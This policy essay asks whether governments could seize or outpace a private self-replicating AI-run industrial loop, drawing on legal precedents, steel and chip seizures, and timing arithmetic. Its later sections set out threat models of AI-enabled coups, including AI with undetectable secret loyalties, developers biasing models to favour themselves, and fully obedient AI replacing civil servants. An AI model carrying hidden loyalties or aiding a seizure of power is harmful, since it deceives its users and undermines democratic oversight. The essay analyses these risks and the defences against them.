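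American courts still use the three-part test of presidential power from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends largely on events.

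Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest class because Congress had set other procedures for taking property, and Truman had used none of them. He also rejected Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a California aircraft plant as a precedent. A president who seized a private loop simply by declaring an emergency would probably be in the same position as Truman.

The ruling still took 55 days. In that time, a loop that doubled every year would grow by 11%, and one that doubled every month would grow to three and a half times its original size. If the government held the factories while the case went on, its engineers could study the machines, even if it later had to return the factories.

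When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his officials told the presidents of the steel companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States, and his order let the companies keep paying dividends. The government wanted the mills to keep making steel, and their owners already knew how to do that. Most wartime seizures were similar, so they are good evidence that a state can take legal command of a plant, but weak evidence that it can run one against its managers' will.

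### A surviving law on plants that refuse military orders

One of the procedures that Truman ignored is still in force. A 1948 law, *Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. 3816), lets the president place a compulsory order with any plant that makes the required military goods or could readily be converted to make them. Congress must already have authorised the purchase of those goods exclusively for the armed forces. If the owner refuses the order or fails to fill it properly, the president can take immediate possession of the plant and operate it. Wilful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison.

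The law would fit a secretive private loop better than the DPA does, because it does not exempt things a company makes only for its own use. A president who used it would also be acting with Congress's authorisation, which is when Jackson thought courts should give presidents the most latitude.

The group could avoid seizure by obeying the government's order. It would then lose the robots it had to deliver but keep its factories. A large order would also take time. The president must notify two congressional committees of any order above $25 million, which would buy 250 robots at the $100,000 each that Davidson and Hadshar assumed, and then wait for 60 days of continuous session, not counting longer recesses. The law lets either chamber block the order during the wait. The Supreme Court struck down one-chamber vetoes of this kind in 1983, so that provision may no longer apply, but the waiting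 period probably still does. A loop that doubled monthly would almost quadruple in 60 days.

A separate provision, *10 USC 2538*, lets the president seize plants that make or could readily make arms and military supplies, but only in wartime or when war is imminent. None of these laws deals with a company that is merely growing too fast. Congress would have to pass a new law for that, and the *Youngstown* majority wrote that it could.

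### The price of a lawful taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. This is normally the market value, the price a willing buyer would pay. Under the 1948 law, the government would take possession but not ownership, so it would owe a fair rent.

If the price matched the value of the machines, buying a fast-growing loop with $4 trillion of capital would cost about three-quarters of what the federal government collected in the 2025 budget year, and the price would double with each year of delay. Buyers would probably pay much more than the machines are worth, because they would expect the loop to keep doubling.

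Full compensation for the factories would also leave the owners as rich as before, and they could use the money to build another self-replicating industry abroad if they had kept the AI and the designs. A state that wanted to lastingly reduce the group's relative share would therefore need to tax the proceeds or make sure that the technology was transferred too.

### Arguments over nationalizing AI companies

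The journalist Spencer Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he argues that a handful of unaccountable people control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction, and that taking it from them is a matter of sovereignty. He writes that outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He proposes using the Defense Production Act for the seizure.

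The law is against him on both points, since the DPA does not allow the government to take over a company, and the Constitution would require payment if another law allowed it. His argument about sovereignty is stronger, and it would apply even more to a private loop, whose owners could produce weapons as well as software. The case for public control also doesn't depend on taking the profits. The Nation (2026) argues that money is a fairly small part of the reason for public stakes in AI companies, since the shares might lose most of their value if AI turned out to be a bubble.

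Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* makes a more conditional proposal, which would be cheaper because the government would buy companies that investors no longer wanted. But the state would have most reason to take over a private self-replicating loop when it was growing fastest, which is also when it would cost the most.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every version of nationalization, both "soft" (government stakes and profit-sharing deals) and "hard" (outright ownership). He argues that both would let officials decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, whereas competition shows which ones work. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

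Thierer's argument is strongest while incumbents are still trying to match the loop. If firms expected the government to seize any successful robot factory, some would invest less or build elsewhere, and incumbents would take longer to catch up. The argument is weaker once one group is so far ahead that nobody is competing with it. A general tax could still help then. In the earlier example, taxing a third of the loop's output doubled the time the group needed to reach parity, without anyone taking over a factory.

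In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it was a good idea. He thought this could happen without formal nationalization. AI companies might work with the Pentagon as large defence contractors do, or join a national effort more or less voluntarily, with the main researchers working at a secure site.

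His deadline has not passed. Officials have become much more involved, as the delayed releases and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic show, but the leading developers are still privately owned and compete with one another. So far the government has mostly told companies whom they may serve and when, and has not taken over the research. Restricting access this way would help the government delay a private loop's use of AI, but would not give it people who could run one.

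### Scunthorpe in one day

A legislature can authorise a takeover within a day, as Britain's did in April 2025. British Steel's works at Scunthorpe had the country's last operating blast furnaces, and the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day there. The furnaces were running short of coal and ore, and a blast furnace that cools down is very hard to restart. Ministers recalled Parliament for Saturday, April 12, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law that evening.

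The act lets ministers direct how a steel company uses its plant, take control of the assets and enter by force if necessary. Managers who disobey risk up to two years in prison. Jingye remained the owner, so the state had only temporary possession. Officials obtained the missing raw materials within days, and both furnaces stayed alight.

Apart from the owner's opposition, almost everything favoured the government. On the morning of the vote, workers stopped Jingye executives from entering the site. The staff knew how to run the furnaces, the technology was old, and many suppliers sell coal and iron ore. A state that seized a private loop could perhaps also pass a law in one day, but it would be taking new machines from the only people who understood them.

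### Nexperia's missing half

The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker whose production was much harder to bring under control. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, in effect a temporary golden share. He feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe.

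In early October, an Amsterdam court went further at the request of Nexperia's European managers. It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. The Dutch side now had legal control of the company, including most of the votes.

It had only part of the production line. Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, in Europe, but about 70% of its chips went through China for cutting, testing and packaging. On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. The Chinese unit told its staff that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and later that month headquarters stopped sending it wafers.

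China began allowing some exports again in November, after talks with the Americans and Europeans. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order, seven weeks after issuing it. The court's measures stayed in force, and the two halves of the company remained in dispute.

The Dutch may still have achieved part of their aim, since they kept the European factories and the technology there. But they had taken over only one stage of the supply chain, and the state that controlled the next stage could block the product. A private loop would have the same weakness unless it made its own chips and machine tools. The American government could seize a robot factory in Texas and still depend on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and rare-earth magnets from China.

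### What would change hands

The state could most easily take the land, buildings, robots and power plants, which would make up most of the loop's capital by value. But without the AI that plans the work and directs the robots, they would be worth little more than other idle machinery.

The AI might not be at the factory. The group could keep the model's weights in a data centre in another country and send the robots their instructions over the internet. If the computers were on site, the group could encrypt the weights or delete them after making a copy elsewhere. A court could order the owners to hand over the passwords and jail them for refusing, but only if the owners were within its reach.

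Officials could use another model instead. The best open-weight models are usually only a few months behind the leaders, so a substitute might be about as capable as the group's earlier AI. But it would lack whatever the group's AI had learned from running those particular machines, such as which settings ruin a gearbox, and officials would have to run experiments on the factory floor to relearn it.

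The machines themselves could be locked. In 2022, Russian troops took farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it went as far as Chechnya, about 700 miles away, where the thieves found that it had been disabled remotely. A group that expected a seizure could build robots that stopped working unless they regularly received a coded signal from its computers. After a seizure, engineers could probably replace the controllers eventually, since the motors and gears would be undamaged, but they might have to do it for millions of machines.

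A government can't seize a company's staff. It can order the company to keep operating, but it ordinarily can't make an engineer stay in the job. A highly automated loop would have far fewer employees than a steelworks, so it would be cheaper to pay them all to stay, but each would be harder to replace. If only ten people understood how the whole system worked, a few resignations could delay the state by months.

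### When a bad handover is good enough

Suppose the state seized a $4 trillion loop that had been doubling every year, and took a year to restart it. The state would lose one doubling but still have $4 trillion of machines. Building a matching loop would have meant redirecting $4 trillion of capital from the rest of the economy. Seizure therefore looks cheaper even when it goes badly, at least before compensating the owners.

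The state may not need to restart the loop for the sceptic to be right. The group's factories stop growing when soldiers cut the power, whether or not officials can ever use them. A failed handover would deprive the state of a source of wealth, and perhaps of its place relative to other countries, but it would still end the private head start in that territory.

Seizure would not end the head start elsewhere. If the group had a tenth of its capital abroad, along with the AI and the designs, it would need 3.3 doublings to recover its former size. That would take just over three years if its capital doubled every year, or just over three months if it doubled every month. Seizure works best when the whole production loop is in one country and the group has not yet copied its most important files to another.

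### Preparing a handover in advance

American bank regulators already take over private banks and keep their services running. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, typically closes a failing bank on a Friday and has customers' accounts working again by Monday. It can do this because the law is already in place, examiners have seen the bank's records, and large banks have to file plans for their own failure. The corporation can also keep the bank's employees on to run the branches and computer systems.

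A government that wanted the option of taking over a private loop could require much the same. Inspectors would need a current list of the sites, machines, data centres and foreign suppliers. An independent body could hold copies of the weights, the robots' control software and the keys that unlock them. Software customers already use this arrangement, called escrow, in case a supplier goes out of business. The state would also need its own engineers who had practised running part of the loop, a stock of imported parts, and supply contracts that stayed valid under a new owner.

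Each of these has a drawback. An extra copy of the weights gives spies another opportunity to steal them, and a group that feared seizure would resist giving anyone the means to carry it out. The state could make escrow a condition of permits or grid connections, preferably through a specific law, since improvised demands would invite lawsuits.

The copies would also go out of date. If a loop doubled every year, about 70% of its machines would be at least six months old, and software deposited six months earlier might still run most of them. If it doubled every month, fewer than 2% would be that old. The group would then have to deposit new software every few weeks, and the state's engineers would have to keep testing it on the newest robots.

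## Whether a state would act in time, and who gains if it does

A government with the right laws, inspectors and spare parts still has to notice the private loop, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the loop grows too large. If this takes less time than the head start the group needs for parity, the sceptic is right that the group will not end up dominant, but whoever controls the government may still gain a great deal.

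### Two response times

The company in Davidson's example has $1 trillion of capital against everyone else's $400 trillion, so its capital must double 8.6 times to reach parity. The table pairs a loop that doubles yearly with a slow response, and a loop that doubles monthly with a much faster one. The way the response time is divided among the steps is only illustrative, because saving a month on any step has the same effect.

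| | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 9 months | 3 months |
| Deciding | 12 months | 5 months |
| Carrying out | 3 months | 1 month |
| Whole response | 2 years | 9 months |
| Private capital by then | $4 trillion | $512 trillion |
| Private share of all capital | 1% | 56% |

In the first case, the government takes two years to act, and by then the group still owns only about 1% of the world's capital. It would need another 6.6 years to reach parity, so the sceptic can be right even if officials are slow.

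A state might be able to take over an existing loop in three months, but it could not build its own that quickly. New American aircraft plants took 31 months to reach full production during the Second World War. If a state spent 21 months noticing the private loop and deciding what to do, then 31 months building its own, the private loop would by then have grown to about $20 trillion, or 5% of what everyone else owned.

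In the second case, the group passes parity about 11 days before the government completes its nine-month response, even though nine months would be fast for most governments. To keep the group's share below 10%, the government would have to finish in less than five and a half months.

Parity may also be too late a deadline. The company's $1 trillion is only about 3% of American productive capital, but on paper that is already enough to match peacetime arms production. A government that feared an armed company would therefore want to act long before the eighth doubling.

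### What a government could see

Factories are much easier to see than software. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson says that chip plants and data centres take months or years to build, and that Americans are already campaigning against data centres near their homes. But a company can improve its software on computers it already owns, and Davidson thinks it could make enormous progress this way without outsiders understanding what was happening.

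A private loop would need a lot of equipment and a lot of power. Buying $1 trillion of physical capital would itself attract attention, since by Davidson's estimate that is more than the US government spends on such capital in a year. Makers of transformers and machine tools would know that one customer was taking a large part of their output. American manufacturers use roughly a fifth of the country's electricity, so a loop with $1 trillion of similar capital might need about 4% of the national supply, and 15% after two doublings. If the group generated its own power, it would still need gas pipelines or very large solar farms.

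The group could hide the purpose of its factories more easily than the factories themselves. A satellite picture shows a new factory but not how much of its output goes into building the next one. The group could register its sites under different companies, place some of them abroad and describe the robots as stock for future customers. Officials might count every factory correctly and still mistake the expansion for an ordinary investment boom.

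Officials would need to count the machines on at least two dates to learn the doubling time. A yearly survey would be frequent enough for a loop that doubled every year. If the loop doubled every month, a year-old count would be too low by a factor of about 4,000.

A smaller seed would give the government more time, but much of that time would pass before anything looked remarkable. A loop that began with $1 billion and doubled monthly would take ten months to reach $1 trillion and another 8.6 months to reach parity.

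Recent work on encryption shows how much governments rely on companies to tell them about new capabilities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics needed to break encryption. A group that planned to outgrow its government would have no reason to tell it about such progress.

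According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. These examinations would help officials judge the AI behind a private loop, but they would need different experts to judge the factories and someone to combine the two assessments.

### Why a government might hold back

The company in Davidson's Forethought piece starts resisting the government before it owns many factories. It lobbies fiercely as soon as it has a monopoly on the best AI, fights antitrust cases in court and tries to make the government depend too heavily on its services.

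A government's dependence on the company may be the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. Suppose the company's AI processes benefit claims and protects military networks. Losing it would cause trouble within days, while the danger from the factories might be years away. Ministers usually find it easier to put off the more distant problem.

Officials might also ask the company's own AI for advice about the company. Davidson told Gultasli that outsiders currently can't tell whether developers have biased their models, for example to speak more favourably about the developer. A government could reduce both problems by keeping a second supplier, even one whose model was several months behind.

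The company's lobbyists could warn, probably correctly, that intervention would disrupt the economy. By the time the loop was worth $4 trillion, many towns and suppliers would depend on it and would tell their representatives so. The money available for lobbying would double each time the loop did. Public alarm might grow too, but it would probably take a frightening event to turn that alarm into a vote to intervene.

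Going to court could help the group even if it eventually lost, because the case could delay the government. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has already lasted most of a year. A delay that long would help the group little if its industry doubled every year. But if it doubled every month, the delay would be longer than the entire head start the group needed, unless judges let the government act while the case continued.

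Officials have a better reason to hesitate if they fear a rival state. Suppose an American loop and a Chinese one each had $4 trillion of capital and doubled every year. If Washington seized the American loop and took a year to restart it, the Chinese loop would be twice its size from then on. The government might therefore leave the owners in charge, or take over but let them keep so much control that little changed.

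Davidson shares some of this fear. He told Gultasli that it would be very dangerous if China raced ahead of the West and developed superintelligent AI. But he also wants governments to start preparing now for an agreement to slow or pause AI development, because negotiating one after a crisis begins could take too long. A similar agreement about factories would let each government stop its own private loops without falling behind the other, provided that each could check the other's compliance.

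Some officials might side with the group because they own its shares, expect to work for it later or believe it is good for the country. If the group's industry doubled every year, it would take 8.6 years to reach parity, and voters could replace those officials in at least two presidential and four congressional elections. If it doubled every month, the group could reach parity before any national election took place.

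AI could also make politics move faster. Davidson expects that technological progress might eventually run at ten times its usual speed, with political crises speeding up to match. A government that took a day to make a decision would then fall as far behind as one that takes ten days does now. He thinks Congress is already too slow, having largely failed to pass meaningful AI regulation.

His preferred remedy is to use AI inside democratic institutions. Governments could explain their constraints to AI systems, which would negotiate with each other and produce a proposal within a day for people to make the final decision. This would shorten the deciding step only if those people accepted the proposal quickly. Even an excellent summary would not settle a legislature's disagreement about whether to stop a popular company.

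### How Washington has treated AI companies

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as a member, along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

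Between them, these officials could do a lot about a private loop. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, the trade commission enforces competition law, and the Pentagon can use the Defense Production Act. A warning from one agency could therefore reach others with the power to act on it. But *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. He described its purpose as keeping America in the lead, and by that standard an American company with the world's first self-replicating industry would be a success.

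Just before the announcement, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which, by Trump's account, they would in effect police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A government with this attitude might take a long time to decide that a cooperative company had become a threat.

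Its response to the encryption work was firmer, though the accounts conflict. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

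If the reports are right, officials chose to ask when they could have tried to compel. Several months passed between the start of private talks in the summer and the public warning in December, even though the companies had volunteered the information and the agency understood the subject better than almost anyone. A self-replicating industry that doubled every month would grow sixteenfold in four months.

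The episode is a poor basis for assuming that a government could notice, decide and act within half a year against a company that was hiding its plans. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, though. OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat, so officials had less reason to hurry than they would with a loop doubling every month. The officials also issued their warning sooner than the companies expected.

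### If the group captures the state

A private group that could take control of its government might not have to outrun it. The Forethought piece on outgrowing the world considers a small group that stages a coup, uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and blocks trade that would spread its technology. Both of the sceptic's answers would fail within that country, because the state would not seize the group's factories and could use permits, export bans and the police to stop domestic firms from matching the group.

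*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could make it easier to seize power. Plotters normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems did their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. They could build AI that was openly loyal to one leader, build AI with loyalties that its users could not detect, or keep the most capable systems to themselves.

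Secret loyalties would be especially useful to a private group. A government that had bought its military planning software from the company might discover during a confrontation that the software had been built to favour the seller. Independent experts could look for such loyalties beforehand, but they would need access to the model and records of its training. Even then, they could not yet be sure of finding a well-hidden one.

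A gradual merger of interests between the state and the company seems more likely than a coup. The government could legally take a stake in the company's self-replicating industry, rely on its AI, and protect the company from competitors and lawsuits. After a few years, it might be hard to tell which controlled the other.

A private group that captured its host government would still face competition from other states. If the group's self-replicating industry doubled every year, those states would have several years to build their own, and the group could not order China's factories to stop. Capture is therefore a serious objection to the claim that a host state would restrain a private group, but a weaker objection to the claim that incumbents as a whole would catch up.

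### What a successful takeover gives a head of state

If the government takes over the $4 trillion loop in working order after two years, the group loses it and the government gains a lead over other states. If the loop kept doubling every year and nobody else built one, it would match the rest of the world's capital in 6.6 years. Other countries would then have the same reasons to worry about the government that incumbents had to worry about the group.

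The loop would also change the government's position at home. If each dollar of capital produced 80 cents of output a year, as in the earlier reinvestment example, the loop would produce $3.2 trillion in its first year under state control, about three-fifths of what the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. After one more doubling, its output would exceed all federal revenue.

Congress has to approve federal spending, so a president could not legally spend this money freely. But Congress restrains presidents partly by refusing them money, and taxpayers restrain governments partly because governments need their work. A president who controlled factories that made robots, weapons and more factories would need less work from taxpayers and less money from Congress, since much of the factories' output would never have to pass through the treasury.

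In an interview, Davidson points out that human soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that human civil servants can question a doubtful instruction or carry it out slowly. AI designed for complete obedience would not resist in any of these ways. Davidson worries that a president could replace much of the civil service with such AI, and that an army of drones and robots could put unprecedented force under one person's command.

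*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that heads of state are among the people best placed to use AI to seize power. They already have legal authority over the armed forces, so they could introduce AI that is loyal to them and present it as ordinary modernisation. A company's chief executive would first have to overcome or bypass the army. By this reasoning, moving a self-replicating industrial system from a private owner to a president could make a coup easier.

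A government may still have good reason to intervene in the loop. An elected president is accountable to voters, judges and a legislature, whereas the owner of a private loop may answer to nobody. Whether the president would really be more accountable than the owner depends on how well those restraints are working when the takeover happens, and on whether the president can use the factories to weaken them.

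### One government project or several owners

The closest existing analysis is about AI development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. It concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

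Merging the AI projects into one would remove competitors who had the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also give everyone else worse access to AI, since a single project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals. And it would bring the project closer to the government, because the president can work closely with one project much more easily than with five.

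A single Western project might, however, have more time for safety, because it would not be racing against other Western projects. It would probably also have better security, since it could draw on government protection and a larger budget. But it would be a more attractive target, and China might respond by speeding up its own work. Forethought finds the overall effects on security and on the race with China unclear.

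Much of this applies to factories. But while a merged AI project would leave no Western competitors, a government that took over a $4 trillion self-replicating loop would leave about $30 trillion of American productive capital in other hands. Other firms could keep building robots unless the government reserved the best AI and the scarcest machines for itself. The danger would grow with the government's share of the country's self-replicating industry, regardless of its share of all capital.

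Forethought suggests limiting the danger of a single project by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publishing what its AI can do, and restricting its right to lobby or invest in the media. But it acknowledges that these limits would depend on policy, which a government can cancel, whereas competing projects restrain one another because each is trying to survive. It also questions whether anything would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

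Courts and legislatures can partly restrain a government that seizes private industry. After the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, he returned them. The court had no army, so it relied on him and his officials to obey. If robots that obeyed the president had been guarding the mills, the ruling would have had the same legal force, but a president could have defied it with much less help from other people.

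The instructions built into the machines are therefore as important as the law. Davidson argues that AI working for a government must refuse some orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors check it for secret loyalties, and that no single person control the most powerful systems. Congress could write such rules into any law that authorised a takeover, but it would need its own engineers to check that the machines followed them.

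Foreign governments could provide another check. Davidson suggested to Gultasli that America's allies might demand switches that could disable AI data centres if Washington cut off the allies' access. He admits the idea is extreme but thinks it would make both sides feel safer. The Netherlands already has some influence because American chip supplies depend on ASML's machines. However, the United States might refuse the switches, and spies or saboteurs might find a way to use them.

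The government could also divide the loop among competing owners. After the Second World War, the US government sold aluminium plants it had financed to two newer companies, Reynolds and Kaiser, and Alcoa's share of new US aluminium production fell from nearly all to about half. If a state divided a $4 trillion loop equally among five owners, each would start with $0.8 trillion, and none would gain on the others if all grew at the same rate. The industry as a whole would keep growing as fast as before.

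Five owners could still merge, form a cartel or support the same politician, so competition authorities would have to keep watching them. The owners would also need separate AI suppliers, because a company whose model ran all five loops might control more than any one owner did.

The faster a government has to act, the harder it is to limit the president's power. If the self-replicating industry doubles every year, Congress has time to debate a takeover, courts can review it, and officials can plan the sale. If it doubles every month, the government may need emergency powers that one person can use within days, which are the powers an ambitious president would want.

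A law passed in advance could reduce this conflict by separating the halt from the change of ownership. It could let the president order the factories to stop at once and leave Congress to decide who would own them. A halted loop does not grow, so Congress could take months to decide even if the loop had been doubling every few weeks. The main drawback of waiting would be that loops in other countries kept growing.
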